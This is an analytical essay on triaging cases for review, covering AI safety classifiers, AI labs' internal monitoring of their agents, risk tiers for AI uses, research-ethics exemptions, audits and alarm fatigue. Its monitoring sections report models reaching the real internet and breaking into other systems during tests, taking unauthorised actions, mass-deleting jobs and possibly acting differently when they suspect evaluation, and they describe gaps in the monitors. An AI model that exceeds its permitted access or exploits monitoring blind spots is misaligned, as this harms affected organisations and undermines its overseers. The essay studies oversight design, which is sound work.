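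In cybersecurity, refusing a legitimate request can leave people exposed. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI can briefly give defenders an advantage over attackers, and that they should use this period to find and repair flaws. If a model refuses to help a hospital find a flaw during that time, the flaw stays open. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such models. But it acknowledges that the same abilities can help criminals steal passwords and exploit flaws, so removing the restrictions for everyone would not solve the problem.

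### Checking the person instead of each request

One solution is verified access, in which the developer checks who a user is, where they work and what they need the model for, then lifts some restrictions for that user. Anthropic planned for this in 2025, when it allowed some users to work with models whose answers the ASL-3 classifiers did not restrict.

Suppose users send a million requests about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The developer then exempts a group of verified researchers, who had sent 60% of the blocked harmless requests. The vetting is imperfect, so this group had also sent 5 of the blocked dangerous requests.

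| | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The classifier checks everyone | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Verified researchers are exempt | 90 | about 2,000 | 4.3% |

The exemption spares 3,000 harmless requests and lets through 5 additional dangerous ones. It is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 600 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true for requests about minor software flaws, but surely not for requests about biological weapons. A developer who lifts weapons restrictions therefore needs much better vetting than in this example, or some other way to catch the five dangerous requests.

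Vetting was poor on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Outside vendors chose the contractors, and the company admits that many of those vendors had no screening that could stop a would-be attacker. The platforms also used a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocks and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so staff could find those exchanges later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

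A developer could stop blocking flagged requests from verified researchers but still log the flags. Someone could then investigate if an account that normally asks about vaccines starts asking how to spread a disease.

Verified access also assumes that the danger comes from the user. Checking users' identities would not have prevented the four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers were legitimate and, as is standard for such tests, used models without the usual cyber safeguards. They told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Identity checks would also not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into the systems of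 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test with reduced safeguards.

Identity checks also create a new kind of false alarm. A biologist at a large university can easily prove where they work, but an independent security researcher who has found hundreds of flaws may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small clinic may not have time for the paperwork.

### What happens to flagged model behaviour

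In alignment oversight, the safety team watches what the company's own AI agents do for its staff. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, describes how the company narrowed the records of this activity down to an amount people could read.

One automated monitor examined the agents' reasoning and answers, and flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered. A second also examined the instructions the agents received, and flagged about 1%. Another automated stage then removed common false alarms, discarding 95% of the second monitor's flags. Software summarised what was left, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) a week across both monitors.

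If the monitor that read the instructions had checked a million exchanges, it would have flagged about 10,000, and the next stage would have kept about 500. That is still a lot to read carefully in a week, which is why the software then selected the most worrying actions, about 30 summaries a week from this monitor. Anthropic's account of its monitoring gives percentages but not total traffic, so an outsider cannot work out how many flags were filtered to produce the 50 trajectories.

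Fifty trajectories a week is ten per working day, few enough that the reviewer in Turan's model would still be fresh. Keeping the load this low makes the researchers depend almost entirely on the filter. Anthropic tested it by adding five transcripts from a staged attack to a day's traffic, and the filter sent four of them on for review. With only five transcripts, that result is consistent with a true detection rate from about 28% to 99%. The company did not similarly test the other monitor's filter, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring whether they then missed more.

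The filter dropped at least two real problems. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the filter for the most serious dangers, such as a model sabotaging safety research. Anthropic also wanted to know about the deletions, since they clearly went against what the users wanted. But a filter that passed on every accident of this size would give the researchers much more to read.

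Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They picked a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not use an automated score. They found few important problems that the automated scoring had missed.

By August, researchers were still reading about 50 trajectories a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists from ai.rud.is. The number seems to be limited by how much people can read, since it stayed the same while Anthropic released more capable models.

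#### Dangers outside the monitored traffic

A filter can't send reviewers activity that nobody monitors. Anthropic's monitoring system for internal use covered only a minority of the work that agents did in sandboxes (isolated test environments). It left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations, and the four break-ins happened during evaluations.

Anthropic found three incidents in July 2026 after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. Staff discovered the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

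The company then ran a much broader search, using software to scan 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The software flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed all of them and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. At a minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to do the same review.

Uniform scrutiny can make sense when machines do it. The wide search used computing power but almost none of the reviewers' attention, and it resolved a question that the narrow search had left open. It still depended on Claude's judgement of other Claude models' conduct. If Claude is inclined to excuse some kind of behaviour, scanning more transcripts will not reveal that behaviour.

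Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

#### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has also added automated steps to the review of its agents before staff get involved. In March 2026, a single AI model reviewed finished sessions and sent suspicious ones to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: probes that check a model's internal activity for warning signs, an AI reviewer that assesses the conduct, and then an investigative agent and an automated investigation that follow up.

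Each layer can filter out some false alarms before they reach a person, but it can also discard a real danger. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the dangerous cases it received, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 66% of those cases would reach a person. More would reach a person if the layers tended to miss the same cases, because the rest would probably pass on any case that one layer did. A company therefore has to test the whole chain rather than just multiply the results for each layer.

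Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards require no judgement about individual actions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, it can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

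An automatic stop suits an alarm that detects internet access from an offline environment, because a model there has no legitimate reason to be online. False alarms should therefore be rare, and one would only interrupt some training. The 35-second limit is less reassuring, because an agent can delete files or send data elsewhere in much less time.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed what Anthropic's evidence on misalignment could support in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October 2026. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher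 risk if there were one.

The monitoring narrows millions of exchanges to 50 trajectories for review. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, a week in which reviewers find little doesn't show that the monitoring works, because there may have been little to find. As models improve, that protection will weaken, and the company will depend more on a filter it has tested only lightly.

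Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to believe that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did not redact anything.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. This put them in much the same position as a university committee that knows a product mainly through the seller's documents.

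Mowshowitz is more sceptical of the monitoring. Anthropic argues that its automated checks would probably reveal a model that often behaved badly. Mowshowitz replies that the company failed to notice its models' access to the internet in some 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This objection is strong for the evaluations, which the monitoring mostly did not cover, but weaker for the monitored traffic, where the system found several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview.

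### A warning that appears almost every time

More sensitive tools will not help reviewers if they raise a warning in nearly every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). When it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

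It is easy to work out how little such a signal can do to sort cases. If F is the share of all cases that a signal flags, the formula for precision becomes

precision = (b × d) / F

Because d is at most 1, precision is at most b / F. With F at 96%, a flagged case is at most about 1.04 times as likely to be dangerous as a case picked at random, compared with about nine times for the check in the earlier example. Among 10,000 cases with 10 dangerous ones, the signal would flag 9,600. Even if all 10 were among them, skipping the unflagged cases would save a reviewer only 4% of the work.

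The model was also right, because the Institute was testing it. Suspecting a test is not misconduct, and a capable model should be able to recognise an artificial situation. The 96% figure is a reason for caution about the whole test, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use.

Researchers can find the cases that matter by checking whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, especially going along with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Researchers can also make tests more like real use by replaying real conversations or simulating a release, which measure misbehaviour more accurately, according to *AI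 safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. OpenAI lists simulated deployment among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and found unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* on the team's behalf that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

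Such tools could uncover dangers that don't appear in a model's written reasoning. But if they report every time a model briefly suspects it is being tested, reviewers will get another warning that appears nearly every time. The tools would be more useful if they picked out the rarer cases in which a model plans to act differently because it thinks nobody is watching.

Human review still works in some places. The Institute's August 2026 report on an incident during its own security tests describes how a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change before it did damage. A reviewer can judge a code change by what it would do, whether or not the model thought it was in a test.

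Review did not prevent all the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the Institute's 43 test runs. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a normal practice for such tests that it has since ended. Given how few runs there were and how often they caused trouble, it would have made sense to watch each one closely.

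## Sorting AI uses before review

The Institute could have watched 43 test runs one by one, but a company with thousands of proposed AI uses a year has to choose which ones to study closely while it still knows little about any of them. It can do this by sorting them into risk tiers, each with a set depth of review. The main designs differ in who assigns the tier and what happens in doubtful cases.

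| Design | Who decides | On what information | If the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt list | A staff member, the applicant or software | Whether the case fits a listed category | A reviewer looks at it |
| Rebuttable presumption | A reviewer, who needs reasons to depart from the default | The category, plus evidence about this case | The default stands |
| Pre-approved pattern | The review body once, then each applicant | Whether the case meets every fixed condition | The case gets ordinary review |
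| Scored tiers | A reviewer with a scoring guide | Severity, reversibility, reach and access | The higher score counts |

US research boards use lists of exempt research, but institutions differ on who applies them. The Veterans Health Administration lets the board's chair, an experienced member, or trained staff decide (VHA, 2019). At the University of Michigan, software can issue an exemption letter based on the researcher's answers, without anyone at the board reading them. Researchers who are unsure whether their study qualifies should submit it to the board.

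The most important part of a presumption is its default, because a busy reviewer will often leave it in place. VHA's boards must presume that research on the expedited list carries no more than minimal risk, and must justify treating a study as riskier. OMB instead presumes that its 15 categories of AI use need more scrutiny. Either default has little effect if a reviewer can overturn it with one sentence.

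To pre-approve a pattern, a review body studies one arrangement thoroughly and then lets anyone repeat it under the same conditions. A company might approve any writing assistant that runs on a particular model, sees no personal data and has a person read its output before anyone acts on it. The US research exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks for adults, works in much the same way. Christine DeLussey, who supervises research review at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told the reporter Young about studies that send adults text messages for three months, reminding them to complete a task or see a doctor. The messages are harmless, but three months is not "brief", so these studies don't qualify for the exemption and need an expedited review. At Michigan, an expedited review takes two to four weeks, compared with less than one week for an exempt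 study.

Scored tiers can handle cases that nobody listed in advance, but adding up the scores can put a serious risk in the same tier as a much milder one. Suppose a reviewer rates each factor from 0 to 3. A tool that could wrongly delay one patient's cancer treatment might score 3 for severity, 3 for irreversibility, and 0 for reach and access, for a total of 6. A newsletter assistant that can post to thousands of subscribers might also total 6, with 3 for reach and 1 for each of the other factors. A review body can prevent this by letting a high severity score set a minimum tier, whatever the other scores are.

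### Four uses on one intake form

A form sorts uses better when it asks about facts than when it asks whether a use is high-risk, which leaves the sorting to the applicant's judgement. On the University of Michigan's exemption form, for example, some answers disqualify a study from exemption, others send it to staff, and software can clear the remaining studies.

A hypothetical county government runs clinics and pays benefits. Its staff propose a grammar checker, a tool that summarises meetings where clinic staff discuss patients, a tool that screens benefit claims, and an AI agent with access to the live systems the county depends on. The county uses a form with five questions to sort these proposals before review.

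| Question | Grammar checker | Meeting summariser | Benefits-screening tool | Agent with production access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Text that staff paste in, with no personal data | Medical details | Claimants' income and health | The payments database |
| What can it change or send by itself? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | It can alter or delete records |
| Will anyone use its output to decide about a particular person? | No | No | Yes | No |
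| What is the worst likely mistake, and can staff undo it? | A clumsy sentence; yes | A leaked diagnosis; no | Lost income; only partly | Deleted payment records; only with good backups |
| How many people could it affect before someone noticed? | A few readers | The patients discussed | Thousands of claimants | Everyone the county pays |
| **Depth of review** | None; staff file the form and start | A privacy check | Full review | Full review and technical limits |

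The first question separates the grammar checker from the summariser, the second picks out the agent, and the third picks out the benefits tool. The county needs all three questions because the benefits tool changes nothing by itself, and the agent's purpose might sound no more alarming than "tidy up old records".

The privacy check for the summariser resembles limited IRB review in research. A study that collects sensitive, identifiable answers can stay exempt, but a reviewer first checks its consent materials and its plans to protect participants' privacy. The reviewer doesn't examine the rest of the study.

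Changing one answer can move a use to a higher or lower level of review. If the grammar checker is a browser extension that reads everything on the screen, including patient records, it needs the privacy check too. If the summariser's notes go into patients' files and doctors rely on them, the third answer becomes "yes" and the tool needs a full review. The benefits tool already gets a full review, but it would also need technical limits if it began rejecting claims by itself. The agent could move to a lower level if it worked on a copy of the database, though it would still need a privacy check because the copy contains personal data.

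Some applicants won't be able to answer every question, such as whether a supplier keeps the text that staff paste in. The county can assume the riskier answer until the supplier replies. This will delay some harmless tools, but applicants who want the tools have a reason to press the supplier for an answer.

### What happened when the US widened its research exemptions

The nearest large-scale test of sorting is the revised Common Rule, which took effect on 21 January 2019. It increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight. Iowa State University's list of the changes includes new exemptions for some behavioural interventions, some uses of identifiable records under privacy rules, and surveys that ask adults sensitive questions and protect the answers. Most minimal-risk studies also no longer need annual review. Officials wanted review boards to spend the time they saved on riskier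 research.

The VA audits the human research at its medical centres every year. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) uses these audits, which cover 107 to 109 sites, and reports that exempt studies rose from 960 (6.1% of active studies) in 2016 to 2,379 (15.8%) in 2021. In an earlier analysis of the same period, 4 of 16 measures of review board performance improved, 4 worsened and 8 did not change. The four that worsened all concerned consent forms or permission to use health information. The results of that analysis are early, because only 48% of the studies followed the revised rule by 2021.

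By 2024 the exempt share had reached 21.9%, and the share of audited studies that needed continuing review had fallen from 83% to 47%. Tsan also tracked five measures of how well VA protects participants. The table combines the annual counts for three years before the change and the three latest years, leaving out the transition and the first years of the pandemic.

| Measure | 2016–2018 | 2022–2024 |
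|---|---:|---:|
| Serious, unexpected harms from research, per 10,000 audited studies | 61 | 64 |
| Missing consent, per 10,000 forms | 6 | 10 |
| Missing permission to use health data, per 10,000 required | 63 | 85 |
| Non-exempt studies run without approval, per 10,000 audited | 0 | 1 |
| Studies that continued after their approval lapsed, per 10,000 needing continuing review | 3 | 14 |

Tsan concludes that the revised rule lightened researchers' work but weakened protection. The first claim is convincing, but the second is doubtful. Missing consent had already risen to 0.11% of forms in 2018, before the rule changed, and was 0.12% in 2024. The last row is based on three studies before the change and seven after it. In a review of Tsan's paper, Rosenfeld (2025) objected that the counts were very small and varied widely from year to year. Rosenfeld also suggested that the extra lapses had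 a cause other than exemptions. The revised rule requires a single board to review a study that runs at several sites, which may have shifted work from trained staff to the research teams.

The steady rate of serious harm is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the exempt studies themselves. VA counted a harm only if a board had judged it serious, unexpected and related to the research. Exempt studies need no ongoing board oversight (University of Oregon, *Exempt Review Changes*), so a board might never learn that one had hurt a participant. The data also lack a comparison group of hospitals that kept the old rule, and they all come from one medical system, whereas many university boards mostly see surveys and interviews.

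The figures don't show the benefit officials hoped for either. If boards used the time they saved to make risky research safer, the rate of serious harm should have fallen, unless it was already about as low as review could make it.

### Letting researchers classify their own studies

At VA, someone other than the researcher decides whether a study is exempt. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wanted to drop that step for low-risk studies. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming the IRB in Experimental Fashion* (2019) sets out the plan. A researcher would answer a few questions online, such as whether the study involves children or anything painful or embarrassing, and could start unless an answer was "yes", in which case the study would go to the board. Ben-Shahar said that well over 95% of the studies that go to social science boards are exempt or expedited.

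Ben-Shahar proposed randomly assigning studies to the web form or ordinary review, then comparing delays, complaints, data breaches, harm to participants and misreporting by researchers. This experiment would have answered many of the questions that the VA audits don't. It had not begun by December 2019, and no results seem to have appeared since. In August 2025 the University of Chicago (2025) still told researchers in its biological sciences division that the board must make the final decision.

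Ben-Shahar wrote that the federal office for research protections permits and even encourages researchers to decide whether their own studies are exempt. The office's own guidance, HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, confirms that the rules allow this but recommends against giving researchers independent authority, because they have a conflict of interest. It accepts a checklist or web form that lets a study start at once, provided the form leads to correct decisions.

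Federal officials once proposed a national tool for deciding exemptions, but according to Walch-Patterson, researchers said they could not support a tool they had no chance to validate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes such a form, which a partnership of federal agencies and universities was already testing. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at 10 universities put 542 studies through the form, and the university boards reviewed the same studies separately. The form took less than 15 minutes on average. It gave a final answer for 264 studies and agreed with the board on 81% of those.

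The association suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% after excluding at least 10 cases in which a university had stricter rules than the government and up to 23 in which researchers had misunderstood the exempt categories. Excluding the first group is fair, and gives about 85%. But researchers would make the same misunderstandings if they decided for themselves, so the second group should count as errors. The form also failed to screen properly for sensitive subjects, such as drug use or crime, in studies that collected names. Its designers have since added questions that send those studies to the board.

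Agreement with a board is also an imperfect standard, since Hall and colleagues found that boards sometimes exempt studies that need review. The 81% doesn't show how many disagreements were misses and how many were false alarms.

Some universities let researchers classify their own studies as exempt from review without waiting for a trial of whether this causes harm. The University of California, Irvine introduced self-classification in April 2018, according to its *Streamlining IRB Exempt Research Review* (2018). UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* excludes studies that, for example, use medical records, recruit children or prisoners, or involve a team member with a financial interest that the university requires staff to disclose. *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025) says that the board sends eligible studies back to researchers to classify. This keeps cautious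 researchers from refilling the queue, but it also denies a second opinion to those who are unsure.

The time self-classification saves depends on the review it replaces. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, describes its check of exempt studies as a "quick look-see" that also confirms basic consent protections. A researcher there may save little time. At Ohio State, a decision typically takes around three weeks, according to the university's *Exempt Research*.

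In an older experiment with research that had no federal funding, the University of Michigan widened exemptions and replaced some annual reviews with reviews every two years. *Balancing act* reports that the changes affected 38% of the projects at the university's social and behavioural board. An audit found that researchers and the board had stayed within the agreed limits, but this does not show that participants were equally safe under the scheme.

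### Objections to lighter tiers

Applicants have a reason to understate risk, and a short form makes that easy. Factual questions help, because "can it delete records?" leaves less room for wishful thinking than "is it dangerous?" Clear definitions help too. In the trial at 10 universities, the form flagged 120 studies because researchers seemed to have trouble with the terms "research" and "human subjects", which looks more like confusion than dishonesty. But the boards reviewed every study in that trial, so researchers gained little by understating risk. People may answer differently when nobody else will read the form, and a review body would need something like random audits to find out.

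Many small risks can also add up. If 1,000 exempt tools each have a 0.1% chance of leaking data this year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. But the cost of review adds up too, so if reviewing one tool costs more than the harm it would prevent, the same is true of reviewing 1,000 similar tools.

The objection is stronger when the tools are connected. Three hundred harmless-looking assistants may all send text to one supplier, where a single break-in would expose all of it. Reviewing each assistant separately would be a poor way to find that weakness. The organisation can instead keep a register of exempt uses and review the supplier once, considering the combined loss. Even exempt applicants would then have to file something, as UC Irvine's researchers do.

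A harder problem is that the exempt class may include a rare use that would be disastrous. In the earlier example, searching the 8,992 unflagged uses for the one dangerous use was worthwhile only if missing it would be worse than doing about 9,000 reviews. The conditions for exemption should therefore limit how much harm a tool can do, not just describe tools that are usually safe. For example, a tool with no access to the hospital's records can't delete them, even if it is misclassified.

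Not every research exemption meets this standard. *Exemptions 45 CFR 46.104*, a copy of the rule from the US Army's medical research command (MRDC), lists as exempt projects that examine public benefit programmes, even those that study possible changes in how much people are paid. That exemption depends on the project's subject, not on how much a participant could lose.

Sorting also takes effort, and every applicant has to fill in the form, including those who will need a full review anyway. If the form takes 15 minutes and clearing a case saves three hours of work, the form saves time overall once it clears more than one case in 12. In the university trial, it gave a final answer in almost half of cases. The designers later moved the disqualifying questions to the start, and in a demonstration a researcher took under four minutes to learn that their study was ineligible. Someone also has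 to write the questions, explain words like "brief" and update the list as AI tools change. Sorting doesn't save time if low-risk cases then join the same queue as the others, as they did at FinCo.

Institutions may also decline to use the freedom a lighter tier gives them. Adrienne Bonilla, who oversees research compliance at the University at Albany, told Young that institutions worry about liability even where the federal rules are flexible.

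### Sorting by what a system can do

If a tier depends on a system's purpose, as it mostly does under the EU's AI Act, an applicant can lower the tier by rewording the stated purpose. An applicant could describe the county's agent as "an autonomous database administrator" or as "a tool to tidy up old records", though the software and the danger would be the same.

A tier based on what the system can do is harder to manipulate than one based on its stated purpose, because the reviewer can check which files and accounts the system can access. The county can also enforce the answer on the form. If the applicant says that the agent only needs to read the database, the IT department gives it a read-only account. An applicant who lied about access to get a lighter review then has an agent that can't do the job, whereas lying about its purpose wouldn't restrict what it can do.

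People can still get around this sorting by splitting the work between two agents or by asking for wider access a month after approval. If one agent reads patient records and another sends emails, neither looks dangerous alone, but together they can leak data. Reviewers therefore have to consider connected systems together and reopen the case for any new permission. A list of permissions can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what each one allows, as the rules for Python may have misled some users of Claude Code.

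This way of sorting produces more false alarms. General-purpose agents can do a great deal, but most people use them for routine work. An engineer who wants an agent to rename some files on a production server would face the same review as one who wants it to rebuild the payments system. The first engineer could avoid the review by giving the agent a copy of the files, but someone would then have to move the results back by hand. The organisation also needs an accurate record of what every tool can access, and many permissions change whenever a supplier updates its product.

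Sorting by access alone would also miss some of the most harmful uses. The county's benefits tool can't change records, so it would rank near the grammar checker, even though an official who trusts its score could stop someone's income. The county should therefore ask about both access and the use of the output, and assign the higher of the two resulting tiers. An applicant could then no longer get a powerful agent into a low tier by understating how it will be used. For tools that only give advice, the tier would still depend on how the applicant says officials will use them.

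## Checking that the sorting works

If an applicant in the hypothetical county misdescribes how officials will use a tool, probably nobody will notice unless someone rechecks the tool after approval. Review bodies seldom reopen a case they have cleared until the tool has caused harm. A review body can therefore clear dangerous uses for years and take the lack of complaints as proof that its sorting works.

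### Random audits

The simplest check is to pick cleared cases at random and review them in full. If a share p of the cleared cases is dangerous, the chance that n random audits find none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

A body that audits n cleared cases and finds none dangerous can be 95% confident that the share of dangerous cases is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

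After 300 clean audits, the upper bound on the share of cleared uses that are dangerous is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A bound of 0.1% is low enough if the worst mistake is a badly written newsletter. For an organisation that clears 100,000 agent actions a year, however, it means that about 100 of them could still be dangerous. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean audits, far more than the number of actions cleared in a year. In the earlier example, where a check cleared 8,992 uses, one of them dangerous, 300 random audits would have about a 3% chance of finding it.

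The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every dangerous case they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. An audit may therefore prove very little if it is done by the same tired people who cleared the cases.

An oversight body can get more from the same number of audits by concentrating them where wrongly clearing a case would do the most harm. Suppose it has cleared 10,000 cases, 1,000 of which involve tools that could damage patient records or payments, and has time for 300 audits.

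| Cleared cases | Audits if spread evenly | Upper bound | Audits if weighted by stakes | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 high-stakes | 30 | 10% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 9,000 others | 270 | 1.1% | 100 | 3% |

If every audit is clean, weighting reduces the largest plausible number of dangerous high-stakes cases from about 100 to 15, but raises the number for the other cases from about 100 to 270. The trade is worthwhile if a high-stakes miss is more than twice as bad as an ordinary one. But 15 undetected threats to patient records would still be far too many, so the body still needs limits on what those tools can do.

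The upper bound is the highest rate of dangerous cases that remains plausible after the audits, and the true rate may be lower. A body that treats the bound as its estimate may conclude from 300 clean audits that 1% of its cleared cases are dangerous. If its break-even threshold is 0.1%, it will go back to reviewing everything, although it has found nothing wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A candid estimate would combine the audits with other evidence, such as how similar tools have behaved elsewhere.

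### Planted test cases

When dangerous cases are rare, random audits can't show how well reviewers spot them, because too few come up. A review body can test reviewers by mixing cases it knows to be dangerous into their ordinary work. The idea predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Many airports use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the scan again without the added image. Airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of scans, partly to make targets less rare and partly to measure each screener's performance.

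Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested the measurement in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. Screeners who scored better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect a real skill.

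Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real bombs. Some planted threats are too easy because they look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this kind of flaw in almost one image in six. They estimated that without it screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so the flaw explains only a little of the gap between planted and real threats.

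It is less clear how much planted images improve the detection of real threats. The experiments on rare targets suggest that planted images should help, but every screener in the airport study saw them, so the study had no comparison group. The screeners' scores rose over the four years, which could mean that they became more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images.

Planted cases suit review bodies that handle many cases better than those that handle few. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners takes about 100 planted images each, and that a fairer basis for penalties would take several hundred. A company that monitors millions of agent actions can easily plant that many. A committee that hears 50 applications a month, 3% of them planted, would need more than five years to reach 100. It could instead have several members separately review the same old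 application with a known problem and see who notices it.

Planted cases also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A company might plant a hundred attempts to leak data and learn nothing about whether its reviewers would notice an agent that quietly changes its own test results.

### Removing checks that change nothing

Each alert or form question uses some of a reviewer's attention, so a review body should record how often each one changes a decision. For a question on an intake form, it would count how often an answer moved a case to another tier or led the reviewer to impose a condition. If no answer has done either in three years, the question is probably a waste of time.

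Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed the alerts in its records system in 2020. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week, and that staff accepted 1.5% of them. Volunteers, most of them trained to modify the records system, looked up when each alert appeared, who received it and what staff wrote when they overrode it. They reviewed 84 alerts, turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. Weekly alerts fell by about 15%, and one unnecessary alert accounted for more than half of that reduction. This suggests starting with the alerts that appear most often. The paper doesn't report what happened to patients.

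A programme at Valley Children's Healthcare offers some evidence on whether cutting alerts is safe. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026), the hospital cut its alerts by more than half over two years, and the time staff spent on them fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. It moved a reminder to turn patients in bed from a pop-up to the nurses' task list, where they could also record each turn. The hardest decision was to switch off alerts that a child's condition was getting worse. Staff were usually acting before the alert appeared, and the hospital found no evidence that they took longer to call for help without it.

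That finding is weaker than it sounds, because few children deteriorate in this way. If 60 had done so since the change and none had waited longer for help, the upper limit from the 3/n formula would still be delays in 5% of cases. The same problem affects a pilot on one unit at Boston Medical Center, where audible alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports no harm from missed heart monitoring and half as many Code Blue emergencies. One unit has few such emergencies, so the fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign in the pilot that the extra alarms, about 78,000 a week, had protected anyone.

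#### A trial that set its limits in advance

Hospitals in Melbourne ran a stricter test on alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce their use of these alarms or to stop using them, at different times. Before the trial, managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 days of occupied beds to justify their cost and the sleep they disturb. The researchers checked every month whether falls had risen past that limit.

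| Change | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed days | Largest plausible increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

Reducing the alarms narrowly passed the test, but eliminating them did not. The estimated increase in falls after elimination could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that eliminating alarms causes falls. But even 157,037 bed days of data weren't enough to settle the question, so a hospital that removes an alarm and sees no harm for a month has learned very little. The "no alarms" wards also kept using some, because staff could overrule the trial when they thought a patient needed one. Allowing these exceptions is a sensible way to remove a doubtful check, though it makes the results harder to interpret.

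#### Weak checks that are worth keeping

An alert that has never changed a decision may still be needed. If it warns of a fatal drug combination that nobody has yet prescribed, its record will look the same as a useless alert's. Before removing a check for a severe danger, the oversight body should test it with a case that ought to trigger it and see whether anything else catches the problem.

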